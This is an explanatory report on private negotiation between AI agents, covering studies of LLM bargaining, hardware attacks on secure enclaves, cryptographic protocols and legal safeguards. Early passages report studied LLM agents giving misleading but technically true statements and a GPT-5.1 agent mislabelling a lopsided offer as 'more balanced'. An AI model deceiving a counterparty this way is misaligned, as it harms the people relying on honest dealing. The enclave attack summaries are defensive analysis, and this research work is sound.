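Miceli-Barone and colleagues studied deception. In some of their grocery negotiations, one agent knew both limit prices and the other knew only its own. The informed agents averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 on an honesty scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. The uninformed agents averaged between 2.25 and 2.69 for credulity, where 2 means assessing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them.

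Despite the deception, the uninformed side got more of the gain with all five models, between 58 and 70 percent, although game theory predicts that the informed side will get most of it. The informed agents tended to concede towards ambitious offers from opponents that didn't know how much they could demand. Revealing a limit price is still unsafe, because the opposing principal could use an ordinary program to calculate offers from it. When the researchers trained both agents to earn more, the outcomes favoured sellers and the total gain fell.

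An agent can catch a lie if it has the facts to check it. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), a study that tested ten recent models, describes a GPT-5.1 agent that called its counteroffer "more balanced" while raising its own share from 27 to 93 percent. The other agent objected, and the two reached a fairer deal. An investor's agent that has read the battery design can check claims about its chemistry, but not a claim that another investor has offered 80, because it has no contact with anyone outside. A budget cap limits how much such a lie can cost the investor.

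### How well the agents bargain

The NDAI theory also assumes that the agents will find the right price. In the earlier example, this was 70, halfway between the inventor's 40 and the full value of 100. Erdogan and colleagues tested a similar situation, in which both agents know the seller's cost *c* and the buyer's value *v*. They scored each price *p* as

4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*) / (*v* − *c*)²

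An equal split scores 1, and a failed negotiation scores 0. With up to six messages, two GPT-6 Sol agents averaged 0.83, equivalent to a split of about 71 to 29. Two Grok 4.7 agents averaged 0.17, equivalent to a split of about 96 to 4.

Grok 4.7's results depended heavily on who made the first offer. Sellers got 98.7 percent of the gain when they opened and 17.4 percent when the buyer did. In the battery negotiation, the same split would put the price at about 99 if the seller opened and about 50 if the buyer did. Several other models reached much fairer deals when they could exchange more messages. Among completed deals, Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six. The parties can therefore improve the odds of a fair price by allowing more messages and choosing the first speaker at random.

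In one condition of the experiment, the agents learned that a deal was possible but not the other side's limit, as they might after a private yes-or-no check like the one for the house sale. Pairs of Grok 4.7 agents still failed to agree in 20 percent of six-message negotiations, and pairs of GPT-5.1 agents failed in 30 percent of four-message negotiations. In the six-message version, revealing both limits raised the average score for seven models and lowered it for three.

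In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, revealing everyone's limits cut Claude Opus 5.5's share of the possible gains from 95 to 64 percent, because sellers asked for more and buyers offered less. But in a separate test where agents exchanged goods, a mediator that knew both sides' exact values and proposed the terms achieved nearly the best possible total. Exact numbers may therefore be more useful to a mediator than to the agents.

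Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied a case closer to ordinary purchasing. The buyer knows whether demand for a product is high or low but the seller doesn't, and the two bargain over a quantity and a payment. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side plays its best strategy and updates its beliefs from the other's offers.

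In the main set of negotiations, the agents reached a deal 98.9 percent of the time and achieved 95.4 percent of the possible gains. But they took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. When the game penalized delay, the agents lost a total of between 21 and 34 percent of the possible gains to it. Liang and Xu describe this as a stress test. Agents in an enclave can exchange offers in seconds, so delay should rarely matter that much.

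In 19.2 percent of negotiations, the weakest group of models made the more serious mistake of agreeing to a contract that lost money for one side, despite instructions to reject such contracts. The middle group did so in 0.6 percent, and the strongest group never did. Erdogan and colleagues found that even Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a losing price in 8.9 percent of negotiations when it knew only its own limit. Ordinary code can prevent this by checking the price against the agent's limit before letting the agent accept.

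An agent can also settle for much less than it could have got. Albayaydh and Zhao had two small Llama models divide two goods that they valued differently. The agents' unstructured agreements averaged 75 to 76 percent of the possible gains, and splitting each good equally would have achieved 75 percent. The averages were 78 and 83 percent with a fixed message format and a program that rejected invalid messages. These are weak models, but checking whether each side profited would not have revealed the missed gains, because both did.

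The division of the gains also depends on which company made the model. When two copies of a model bargained in Liang and Xu's tests, the buyer got an average of 40 percent of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. When the companies' strongest models faced each other, Alibaba's kept only 27 percent as the seller. The prompts' information about how much agents would lose by waiting had an even larger effect, accounting for 90 percent of the explained variation in the split. A principal can therefore try to improve its share by telling its agent to bargain as if it would lose little by waiting.

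Stephenson and colleagues tested budget caps and acceptance thresholds in a model that assumed pricing errors average zero, but the errors in these experiments often favour one side. If the inventor's agent kept only 27 percent of the gain, the battery would sell for about 56 instead of 70. A threshold of 70 would block that sale, leaving the inventor with 40. A threshold of 50 would allow it, but the investor could then instruct its agent never to offer much more than 50.

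## What attacks on the hardware do to the guarantee

Budget caps, acceptance thresholds and code that checks attestations all depend on the processor to keep the host out of the enclave and to sign only accurate reports. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published at least five attacks that defeat one or both of these functions on Intel or AMD server processors. TEE.fail and DDRop require physical access to the machine. Mior, Skyfall and an attack on AMD's Milan processors require only control of software and firmware that the host already runs.

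### Attacks that need physical access

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker must control the operating system and put a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. They built the equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier research had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000.

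The attack exploits a tradeoff in the design of server chips. Intel's earlier enclaves on PCs had stronger memory encryption but protected at most 512 megabytes. To protect up to a terabyte, Intel adopted a simpler scheme that always turns the same data, stored in the same place, into the same encrypted text. Someone watching the memory can use these repetitions to learn about the data.

The researchers extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that had every security update. Whoever holds this key can sign a report stating that any program is running in a genuine enclave, even from a computer that has no enclave. The researchers also presented an NVIDIA GPU's attestation from a different computer as their own, then ran AI software with no protection. Linking the GPU's report to the processor's, as described earlier, doesn't prevent this once the host can forge the processor's report.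 On AMD's recent Zen 5 chips, the team extracted a signing key from software inside a confidential virtual machine.

TEE.fail only observes memory, whereas DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, interferes with it. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) list $159 of parts per device when building ten, excluding design work and assembly. Installing the device takes minutes, and the rest of the attack happens in software. The researchers compare encrypted memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates. If someone stops the owner from adding a line, the old text still reads normally, and nothing shows that it is out of date.

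In Intel TDX's default mode, an attacker using DDRop can switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copy its memory in readable form and then restore the original state. Each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success. Intel's optional stronger mode prevents this, but the attacker can still start a malicious virtual machine and give it the measurement of a trusted program. The processor then signs a valid report that identifies the malicious machine as the trusted program. The stronger mode would therefore protect a battery design inside a genuine enclave, but the inventor could still send the design to a fake one.

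DDRop also interferes with confidential virtual machines on AMD processors, though the researchers forged attestations only on Intel processors. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop is the first attack to interfere with the DDR5 memory in current cloud servers. The researchers have published the board designs and the attack code, so later attackers need much less skill.

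### Attacks through the host's own software

*Mior* (2026) shows that a malicious host can read and change the memory of a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP, AMD's counterpart to Intel TDX, or forge its attestation. The attacker must control the hypervisor, which runs the virtual machines, and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. The attack also needs a device such as a graphics card, which a server built for language models usually has. Restricting physical access to the data centre does not prevent the attack.

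The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the memory attack worked in all 1,000 attempts. The ETH Zurich researchers ran it on only one Zen 5 model, the EPYC 9135. They think AMD's two previous generations may also be vulnerable, but they could not test them because they had no way to change the BIOS on those machines.

Skyfall, made public in the same week of November, requires only control of the hypervisor. *SKYFALL* describes how privileged software can recover data that a virtual machine has left in the processor's cache. The team obtained a disk-encryption key this way, after changing the victim's operating system so that it paused while the key was exposed. They say a real attacker could reach the same moment by making the virtual machine run one step at a time. Skyfall doesn't forge attestations. It seems better suited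 to stealing a key or a limit price than a long design document, though a stolen key may open the file that contains the design.

The attack on Milan, the first generation of AMD chips with SEV-SNP, undermines how customers check for security updates. Each firmware version signs its attestations with a different key. In simplified form, the chip starts from a secret root seed and hashes it once for each version below 255. Firmware at version 20 receives the result of 235 hashes. It can hash once more to get the key for version 19, but it can't reverse a hash to get the key for version 21. So a host that installs old firmware with known flaws can sign only as old firmware.

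Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root seed using software alone. Anyone with the seed can calculate the key for every version, including ones that AMD hasn't released. The host can run firmware from 2021 and present a report that describes a fully updated machine.

### What the makers have fixed

| Attack | Access needed | Special equipment | Fix as of early December 2026 |
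|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Physical, plus the operating system | Under $1,000 | None planned by AMD; Intel can't change the encryption in existing chips |
| DDRop | One brief visit, plus the host's software | $159 in parts | Physical attacks are outside both makers' stated scope |
| Milan root seed | Control of the firmware | None | AMD sees no need for action |
| Mior | Hypervisor and BIOS | A device such as a graphics card | First update in August, server firmware due in December |
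| Skyfall | Hypervisor | None | First update in August, server firmware due in November |

AMD supplies the server firmware to server manufacturers, which have to pass it on to their customers, so an inventor negotiating in December 2026 can't assume that a host has the complete fix for Mior.

Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that no update could change how existing processors encrypt memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 server chips as affected. DDRop exploits a gap in the design of the memory encryption, so a complete fix probably also requires new hardware, though firmware might block some ways of exploiting the gap.

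AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the first step of the attack on Milan processors as an old problem that firmware has prevented since 2021. When Shen and Qin reported that they could extract the seed, AMD replied that it needed to do nothing, since the attack depends on that first step. But the host chooses which firmware to install, and Milan's start-up code, which nobody can change after manufacture, will accept the old version. The 2021 fix relied on customers being able to see the old version in the attestation, but a host with the seed can hide it. An inventor whose counterparty runs the machine should therefore refuse Milan processors. Later generations have an additional firmware check that blocks the first step.

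Patching protects a machine only from attacks that somebody has reported. Two attacks before Mior, *RMPocalypse* (October 2025) and Fabricked (April 2026), also let a malicious host read protected memory and forge attestations on AMD servers. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists fixes for Fabricked, but they don't stop Mior, which uses a different flaw. A Zen 5 server with every update available in June 2026 would still have been vulnerable to Mior, and an inventor would have had no way to know.

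### The dispute over physical access

AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel takes the same view. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier disagrees. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), he concedes that the attacks need physical access, "but that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

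The manufacturers reasonably argue that a processor can encrypt what it sends to memory but can't guard the memory modules, the wiring or the room, and that strong encryption is slow across a terabyte of memory. Chuang and colleagues note that manufacturers designed these chips for data centres, where the operator provides physical security.

However, many customers use enclaves because they don't want to trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues studied blockchain networks that let anyone join from any location with a machine that presents a valid attestation. One of them, BuilderNet, processes millions of dollars a month. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator could extract its secrets and profit from other people's transactions undetected. The network's design relied on a protection that the chip makers had never promised.

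How much the exclusion matters depends on who hosts the server. At a large cloud company, thousands of employees may be able to manage servers remotely, while far fewer can open a particular server. An enclave that stops only the remote staff still blocks most of the people who could steal a design. If the investor keeps the server in its own office, the company the inventor fears controls both the software and the room, so it can attempt the physical attacks that the guarantee excludes.

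A maker may fix a physical attack that its threat model excludes, and it may also exclude some software attacks. In December 2025, AMD released fixes for a physical attack on its security processor, although AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* acknowledges that the attack falls outside the threat model. AMD's *SNPeek* treats as out of scope some attacks by the host's software, in which a malicious hypervisor infers secrets from side effects of a program's activity, such as its timing. AMD says it has added features to Zen 5 that address some of this leakage. An inventor should therefore read the maker's list of exclusions and not rely on the general claim that an enclave keeps the host out.

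### Sending a secret to a fake enclave

A forged attestation can expose a secret before the negotiation begins. The forged report passes every check, so the inventor's code sends the battery design to an ordinary computer that the investor can read. As in a relay attack, the design is encrypted for the wrong machine, but a forgery can succeed even when the inventor's code correctly checks that the report is tied to the connection.

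Afterwards, the investor can still run the agreed program on the design, let the two agents bargain and end the talks without a deal. The inventor sees an ordinary failed negotiation and believes the enclave has deleted everything.

An attacker can keep using a stolen attestation key after removing the equipment. The chip's maker could revoke the key's certificate, but it would first have to learn about the theft.

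### Reading or changing a genuine enclave

The attestation can be accurate even during a memory attack. The agreed program runs on genuine hardware and deletes the design on schedule, but the host copies the design from memory while the agents are discussing it.

This kind of attack has to happen while the secret is in memory. If the design spends one hour in the enclave and the program then destroys its keys, an attack discovered a year later generally can't recover the design. However, the host might have recorded the encrypted memory, and TEE.fail showed that such recordings can reveal some information when the same data always produces the same encrypted text.

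An attacker who can write to memory can also change the result. An inventor who hosted the enclave and used Mior could raise the budget in the investor's instructions from 50 to 90, or replace a neutral model's "NO" with "YES". The investor therefore also has reason to object to hosting the enclave on the inventor's server, even though the invention isn't the investor's secret. The cap and threshold described earlier would not help if they were stored in the same enclave. The investor's own computer should check the price against the budget again before releasing any money.

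Neither kind of attack necessarily leaves a trace. DDRop's attacker can restore the victim's memory, and the victim's attestation status never changes. The inventor may suspect theft only when the investor launches a similar battery two years later, and would then have to show that the investor hadn't developed it independently. Stephenson and colleagues' limit on the value of the secrets the hardware can protect depends on the chance of detection. With these attacks, detection has to come from cameras, access records and coworkers who report what they saw.

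### How a broken MPC run differs

In a garbled-circuit comparison of limit prices, the buyer's limit never leaves the buyer's computer in readable form, so the seller learns nothing more about the buyer by taking its own machine apart. If the protocol has malicious security and the seller tampers with the messages, the buyer's agent detects this with near certainty and stops, whereas an inventor whose enclave has failed may never find out.

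MPC can also fail without anyone noticing. A party's limit can leak through spyware on its own computer or a programming error, and the servers that compute on shares can secretly combine them. In the Danish beet auction, two organisations with opposing interests would have had to collude to do this, whereas one dishonest host is enough to break an enclave.

The amount at stake is different too. A broken price comparison reveals a number, and a broken enclave can reveal the whole invention.

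### Whose machine to use

The worst place to run the enclave is on a machine the other side owns. An investor who hosts it can prepare for weeks, install any firmware and control who enters the room. A DDRop device costs less than most patent lawyers charge for an hour, and nobody outside the company could notice it. Even if the investor is honest, the inventor can't verify that, which is the problem the enclave was supposed to solve.

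A large cloud company with no interest in the deal is a much safer host. To steal the design, the investor would have to bribe or deceive someone who can control the right server and, for TEE.fail or DDRop, someone with physical access to it. They would have to do this before the negotiation starts.

The parties should check that the cloud company has no stake in the deal, since many large cloud companies invest in start-ups and develop their own products. If the investor is the cloud company's venture-capital arm or its largest customer, a different company that both sides accept should host the enclave.

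De Meulemeester and colleagues list other ways to get physical access. Someone could plant a device while the server is in transit, or a government could compel the operator to let its personnel in. For a commercial battery deal, compelled access is probably a small risk. But if one side is a state-owned company, or the invention has military uses, the parties should look for a host in a country whose government has no stake in the outcome.

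### Approved machines and proof of location

Attestation doesn't show where a server is, so several blockchain projects are adding two checks that Chuang and colleagues describe. Location verification shows that the processor is in a secure cloud data centre. A stricter version accepts only individual processors on an approved list.

For a negotiation, the list could work like this:

1. A party that both sides trust, such as an auditor, records the identities of processors in a guarded data centre.
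2. The enclave sends its attestation, which traces back to a key belonging to one processor.
3. After the usual checks, each side looks for that processor on the list.
4. If the processor isn't there, neither side sends its secrets.

Checking the processor against the auditor's list defeats an investor who extracts a key from a server in its own office, because that server's processor isn't on the list. This is the best available defense against TEE.fail. It is less effective against DDRop if an insider has already visited an approved machine, and it doesn't stop Mior or Skyfall, which work on a machine in its approved location. An attacker might also have extracted a processor's key before the auditor listed the processor, so the auditor should ask where the server came from and inspect it for added hardware.

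The two parties can make tampering less useful by picking a processor at random from the approved list shortly before they start. If an insider has tampered with 5 of the 2,000 processors on the list, the chance of picking one of them is 1 in 400. The parties have to make the random choice themselves, because a dishonest host would pick a processor it had tampered with. Cloud customers don't ordinarily choose individual processors, so the provider would have to offer this as a service.

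### Minimum firmware versions

The parties can agree to reject any attestation that reports firmware older than a certain version. For an earlier flaw in how its processors load updates, AMD confirms that a virtual machine can use its attestation report to verify that the fix is in place. For Mior and Skyfall, the rule should require the complete fix. Until a server has that fix, the parties can wait or use a different kind of processor.

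This takes almost no effort, and it forces a dishonest host to find a new flaw instead of using a published one. It doesn't help against TEE.fail or DDRop, which work on fully updated machines, or on Milan, where the host can forge the version number. A sensible rule therefore lists acceptable processor models as well as firmware versions. The parties also have to update it, since a rule written in March 2026 would have accepted machines vulnerable to Fabricked.

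### Fresh keys and short-lived secrets

A breach does much more damage when one key protects many secrets. Secret Network, a blockchain valued at about $57 million, promised private transactions and stored one master key in the enclaves of all its validators, the computers that run the network. Chuang and colleagues obtained the key by attacking a single machine, which broke the whole network's confidentiality.

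A negotiation should create new keys each time and destroy them afterwards. If the host records the encrypted messages and breaks into the machine a month later, it will find no key that can decrypt them. New keys don't protect a secret that the host reads during the negotiation. They also don't help if the inventor has connected to a fake enclave, because the attacker then has the new keys too.

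Some secrets also lose their value quickly. A sealed bid is worth little to a thief after the auction closes, and a limit price may be out of date by the next contract. But a battery's chemistry can stay valuable for ten years, and the inventor can't change it the way they could change a stolen password.

The inventor can at least send the formula into an enclave less often. The two sides could first use MPC to check whether the investor's budget covers the least the inventor would accept. If it doesn't, the talks end without exposing the formula. If it does, the inventor could start with test results and send the formula only if the investor's agent still chooses to proceed.

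### Shares on different makers' chips

A secret can be split between an Intel machine and an AMD machine so that a thief needs both shares. This protects it against flaws in one maker's products. Mior, Skyfall and the Milan attack would each expose only the AMD share, which looks like random data. The two machines should also have different operators, because TEE.fail and DDRop affect both makers' products, and an operator who ran both machines could attack them together.

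Like splitting a secret among cloud providers, this protects a stored design but not one that an agent has to read in one piece. It works better for calculations on shares. For example, the two mediators in the protocol by Sakuma and colleagues could each run in an enclave, one on Intel and one on AMD. Two dishonest operators would have to break both processors to combine the agents' scores. If one maker's chip turned out to have a flaw, the agents would know to move their next negotiation, and the scores from earlier ones would still be secret.

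## Choosing a protocol by cost, trust and availability

A dishonest host can copy everything an enclave reads, so negotiators should keep enclaves for work that cryptography can't yet do. Two principals can choose a method in five steps:

1. Drop any secrecy they don't need. If a supplier publishes its catalogue, the manufacturer can download it and search it on its own computer.
2. Write down the output and who receives it, and check what each side could infer from it.
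3. Pick the simplest method that can produce the output. Two-party computation suits a comparison of numbers, PSI a comparison of lists, and a zero-knowledge proof a claim about a record. Material that somebody has to read and judge needs an enclave or a person under contract.
4. Estimate how much a leak would cost, and for how many years.
5. List what the method can't enforce, such as payment, and cover it in a contract.

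The fourth step can reverse the result of the third. For example, an enclave secure enough to protect a limit price may be too weak to protect a chemical formula.

| Method | What it can compute | What it reveals | Whom to trust | Running cost | If it fails | Available now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-party computation | Price comparisons, choices among a few packages | The agreed output | Your own computer and the cryptography | Kilobytes per comparison | The other side learns a limit price | Free libraries |
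| PSI | Exact matches, counts, thresholds | Matches or a count, and list lengths | The same, plus whoever certifies the lists | Low for exact matches, hours for large fuzzy ones | The other side learns the whole list | Free libraries |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A public formula applied to one side's records | Whether the claim is true | Whoever signed the records | About a cent per report | A false claim passes | Free libraries, but few signed records |
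| Model in an enclave | Anything the model can read and judge | The agreed output, and the secret if a deal follows | Chip maker, host, program and model | Ordinary AI use, somewhat slower | The host copies the whole secret, perhaps unnoticed | Rented machines |
| Model under MPC or homomorphic encryption | The same, in principle | The agreed output | The cryptography, and often servers that don't collude | Minutes per token | Servers that collude can read the secret | Research software |
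| Person under contract | Anything a person can judge | Whatever the person passes on | That person | Professional fees | The victim can sue | Almost everywhere |

MPC libraries such as MP-SPDZ are free to download, and the large cloud companies rent out confidential virtual machines. Someone still has to build these into a negotiation program that both sides accept, which costs far more than running it. Schneier calls MPC and homomorphic encryption "expensive, esoteric techniques", which is fair when they are used to run a language model but not when they are used only to compare prices.

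### Running a language model under encryption

Running the investor's agent inside a cryptographic protocol would remove the inventor's need to trust any host, but it requires too much computation.

Garbled circuits are impractical for running a large language model. A model with 7 billion parameters does roughly one multiplication per parameter for every token, and multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes about 500 AND gates. At 32 bytes per gate, each token would require 112 terabytes of encrypted tables, which would take about 25 hours to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

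Secret sharing does much better, because the computers can combine many multiplications into one exchange of messages. The slow parts are the steps between the multiplications. For example, a model repeatedly turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to one, which requires exponentials and division. On shares, each of these operations takes several rounds of messages. If a token needed 3,000 rounds and each took a twentieth of a second, the computers would spend two and a half minutes waiting for the network. They therefore have to be close together, ideally in one building, although their owners are not supposed to collude.

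Homomorphic encryption avoids the rounds of communication, because the model's owner does all the computing on the encrypted design. But the usual schemes for this arithmetic support only addition and multiplication, so programmers have to approximate the other steps with polynomials. Each operation adds a little noise to the encrypted numbers, and the computer has to refresh them with a slow procedure called bootstrapping before the noise corrupts the data. The inventor also gets no proof that the owner ran the agreed model.

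Suppose two agents exchange 20 messages of 500 tokens each. At the five minutes per token that Duddu and He cite for a 7-billion-parameter model under MPC, writing those 10,000 tokens would take 35 days, not counting the time to read the design. Newer systems are probably faster, but even with a hundredfold improvement, writing would still take more than eight hours. Larger models take longer per token, and models that reason at length before answering produce many more tokens.

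Encrypted inference was not practical for a negotiation of many turns at the end of 2026. A single yes-or-no verdict is a more realistic goal, since the model produces only one token after reading the file.

### The cryptographic warnings of December 2026

Cryptographic protocols also depend on mathematical assumptions, some of which came into doubt in late 2026. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the announcement, which also cited discoveries by AI companies that affect cryptography already in use. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying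 mathematics, but the two companies say the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards issued by NIST, the US standards institute.

CircleID's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Cryptographic Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* notes that neither company has named the algorithms. Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare and received a briefing, advises people to suspect anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of public-key cryptography. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers believed, and that RSA and 384-bit curves might do as a stopgap. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA already recommended RSA and 384-bit curves before the discovery and their appearance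 in the new advice may mean nothing.

If Valsorda is right, most of the methods in the table have a weak part. The small numbers from the parts example show what a break would do to PSI based on Diffie-Hellman, although real systems usually run it on elliptic curves. The manufacturer's agent sent 69 and got back 85. Anyone who can work out which power turns 69 into 85 has the supplier's secret, 7. The manufacturer could then mask every part in the industry catalogue with that power and look for the results in the supplier's masked list. It would find the motors and pumps as well as the two matches. It could do this years later from saved messages.

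The other methods would fail in different ways:

- In the oblivious transfer described earlier, the seller's agent could work out the second private key and obtain both labels for every input. It could then test every price and find the buyer's limit. The seller's own inputs would stay hidden, because the two public keys look alike even to someone with unlimited computing power.
- Groth16 proofs rely on elliptic curves, so a supplier might forge one. Old proofs would not start leaking the data behind them, because their secrecy doesn't depend on the curves being hard to break.
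- Intel signs attestations using a 256-bit curve and AMD uses a 384-bit one. An attacker who could break the curve could forge an attestation without touching a chip.
- If the inventor's connection to the enclave uses only elliptic curves to agree on keys, anyone who recorded it could later decrypt the design.

The recorded connection is the most urgent to fix because a later fix can't protect what has already been recorded. Valsorda advises using ML-KEM, NIST's post-quantum method for agreeing on keys, everywhere. Programmers can also build oblivious transfer from post-quantum methods, and PSI from oblivious transfer. Quantum attacks don't appear to affect the hashing in garbled circuits. When most of the servers are honest, secret sharing doesn't rely on any problem being hard to compute, though the connections between the servers do.

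The post-quantum method ML-KEM and most homomorphic encryption rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on lattices. One describes a new quantum attack, but Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that it would take many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three papers support the security of lattice methods.

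Nobody outside a small group can currently say how serious the undisclosed flaws are. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre sees no immediate threat, but that its technical chief called the discovery valid. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) concludes that organisations should be able to swap algorithms quickly and should not rely on any single one. A negotiation program should therefore be designed so that its elliptic curves can be replaced.

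### Private AI services already in use

AI products already use enclaves on a large scale. When a WhatsApp user asks for a summary of unread messages, the phone first checks the attestation of one of Meta's enclaves and compares its measurements against a third-party ledger. According to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), the phone then encrypts the request with a temporary key that Meta can't obtain, and a model processes it inside a confidential virtual machine. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute do similar work for requests too demanding for a phone. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal, runs Confer, a chatbot whose conversations only the user can read (Constantin, 2026, *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*).

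The WhatsApp system shows how much checking such a service needs. Before its launch, the security firm Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks reviewing it and found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists them all. One serious flaw was that the attestation didn't guarantee that a report was recent. Some of the flaws undermined the promise that Meta couldn't read messages. Meta has fixed them, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), but the review missed the relay attack described earlier. Two principals who commission a program for one deal are unlikely to pay for 12 weeks of auditing.

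Each of these services protects one user from one provider. The user owns the whole secret and receives the answer, so it doesn't matter how much the answer reveals. In a negotiation, two opponents each supply a secret and both see the output, and either may enter false data or try again with different numbers. The services show that large models can run in enclaves for millions of people, but provide no evidence about limits on repeated runs, hidden messages in contract terms or agents that deceive each other.

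A few other systems come closer. Signal uses enclaves to find which of a user's contacts have joined. This is a form of list matching, although it too protects users from the operator. Ethereum block builders use enclaves to arrange transactions from competing traders. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a defence of enclaves, puts the share of blocks built this way at 40 percent. Of the deployed systems mentioned so far, J.P. Morgan's Prime Match and the Danish beet auction are the clearest cases of parties trading on secret inputs, and both use MPC.

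### Whether enclaves are good enough for private messages

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, doubts that enclaves can adequately protect even one user. End-to-end encryption gives users a mathematical guarantee that the company carrying their messages can't read them. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) worry less about AI that runs entirely on the phone. When a feature needs a company's server, the guarantee depends on hardware, and they question whether that solves the problem.

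*AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a related article by dkg for the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that confidential cloud computing has "shaky foundations", especially against a host as powerful as Meta, and that anyone who wants AI in a chat should run it locally. The hardware attacks support this argument. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system built on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs, and Meta controls the hypervisor and BIOS. The Mior attack needs little more than that control if the processor is vulnerable and lacks the fix.

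Defenders of enclaves point to adoption and improving hardware. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be* cites Apple and Signal as users and says that designers of MPC and proof systems are adding enclaves as a second layer of protection. Schneier describes the benefit more precisely, as separating the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. Meta would have to defeat AMD's protection to read a message in an enclave, but could read it directly on an ordinary server. Adoption by itself is weak evidence of security, because customers wouldn't notice if a host secretly copied their data.

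EFF also asks that AI features never leak encrypted conversations automatically, that AI built into a device read them only with the user's consent, and that users can easily turn the access off. Apple has met a related demand with a setting that excludes chosen apps from Siri AI, according to *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI* (Klosowski, 2026). The setting controls what the AI may read but doesn't resolve the doubts about enclaves.

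The objection is weaker for negotiators who use a neutral host. WhatsApp users can't choose one, because their host is Meta, the company they want protection from.

### Planned networks for agents

Tenon, a planned network for AI agents that work across companies, would be closer to negotiation. The technology firms Affinidi and Terminal 3 announced it at the Singapore Fintech Festival on 19 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Affinidi and Terminal 3 Plan Network to Govern Cross-Company AI Agents* (2026), it would verify each agent's identity and authority, apply each organisation's policies, replace sensitive details in prompts and run protected work in enclaves. The first tasks would be in banking, such as overseas transfers and disputed card charges. The firms gave no launch date and named no participating bank.

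A verified identity would help enforce a cap on repeated runs. Tenon would also keep a private, unalterable log of every call and action, which is useful when a customer disputes a transfer. But conditional disclosure depends on deleting what the agents read, and the log would preserve the secret if it recorded their messages in full. A version for negotiations could record only that two agents met and which program they ran.

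Google's *System for a Secure, Outcome-Based Synthetic Labor Market Using Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) is a patent that describes an architecture, not a product, for a market where companies hire AI agents and pay them for verified results. The agents would work inside enclaves, so neither the host nor the agent's supplier could read the customer's data.

### What people and the law can do

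A trusted person can replace many of these protocols. An escrow agent can hold a sealed price from each side and announce whether they overlap. A mediator can speak to each side in private and suggest terms that neither had listed, for example after noticing that the house seller would accept $8,000 less in exchange for two more months. But a mediator who depends on one side for future work may favour it, and people work too slowly for agents that make thousands of small deals a day.

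Escrow can also secure the payment after a cryptographic protocol has found a deal. A blockchain program could hold the money instead. Allen and colleagues note that blockchains are very hard to shut down, but don't keep data confidential by default and make payments irreversible. Such a program could therefore hold the payment but not the invention, and an agent's mistake would be hard to undo.

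Contracts and other law have to cover several matters that no protocol can settle:

- Whether an agent's acceptance binds its principal. The parties should agree on this in writing before the agents meet.
- False inputs. A supplier can promise in the contract that its meters cover the whole factory, and owe damages if they don't.
- Use of the secret after a deal.
- Duties to disclose. A house seller may have to report a leaking roof whatever the program keeps hidden.
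- Competition. Two rival suppliers that use MPC to coordinate their prices may be breaking the law even if neither sees the other's figures.
- Records. A company may have to keep documents that an enclave would delete.

### The house sale

The buyer and seller should use the binding, one-time check described earlier, in which each answers yes or no to an independent valuation of $230,000. If this is their only deal, they don't need cryptography, because a lawyer or escrow agent can collect the answers and announce only whether both were yes. The intermediary never learns either side's limit, so there is little to leak and little reason to offer a bribe.

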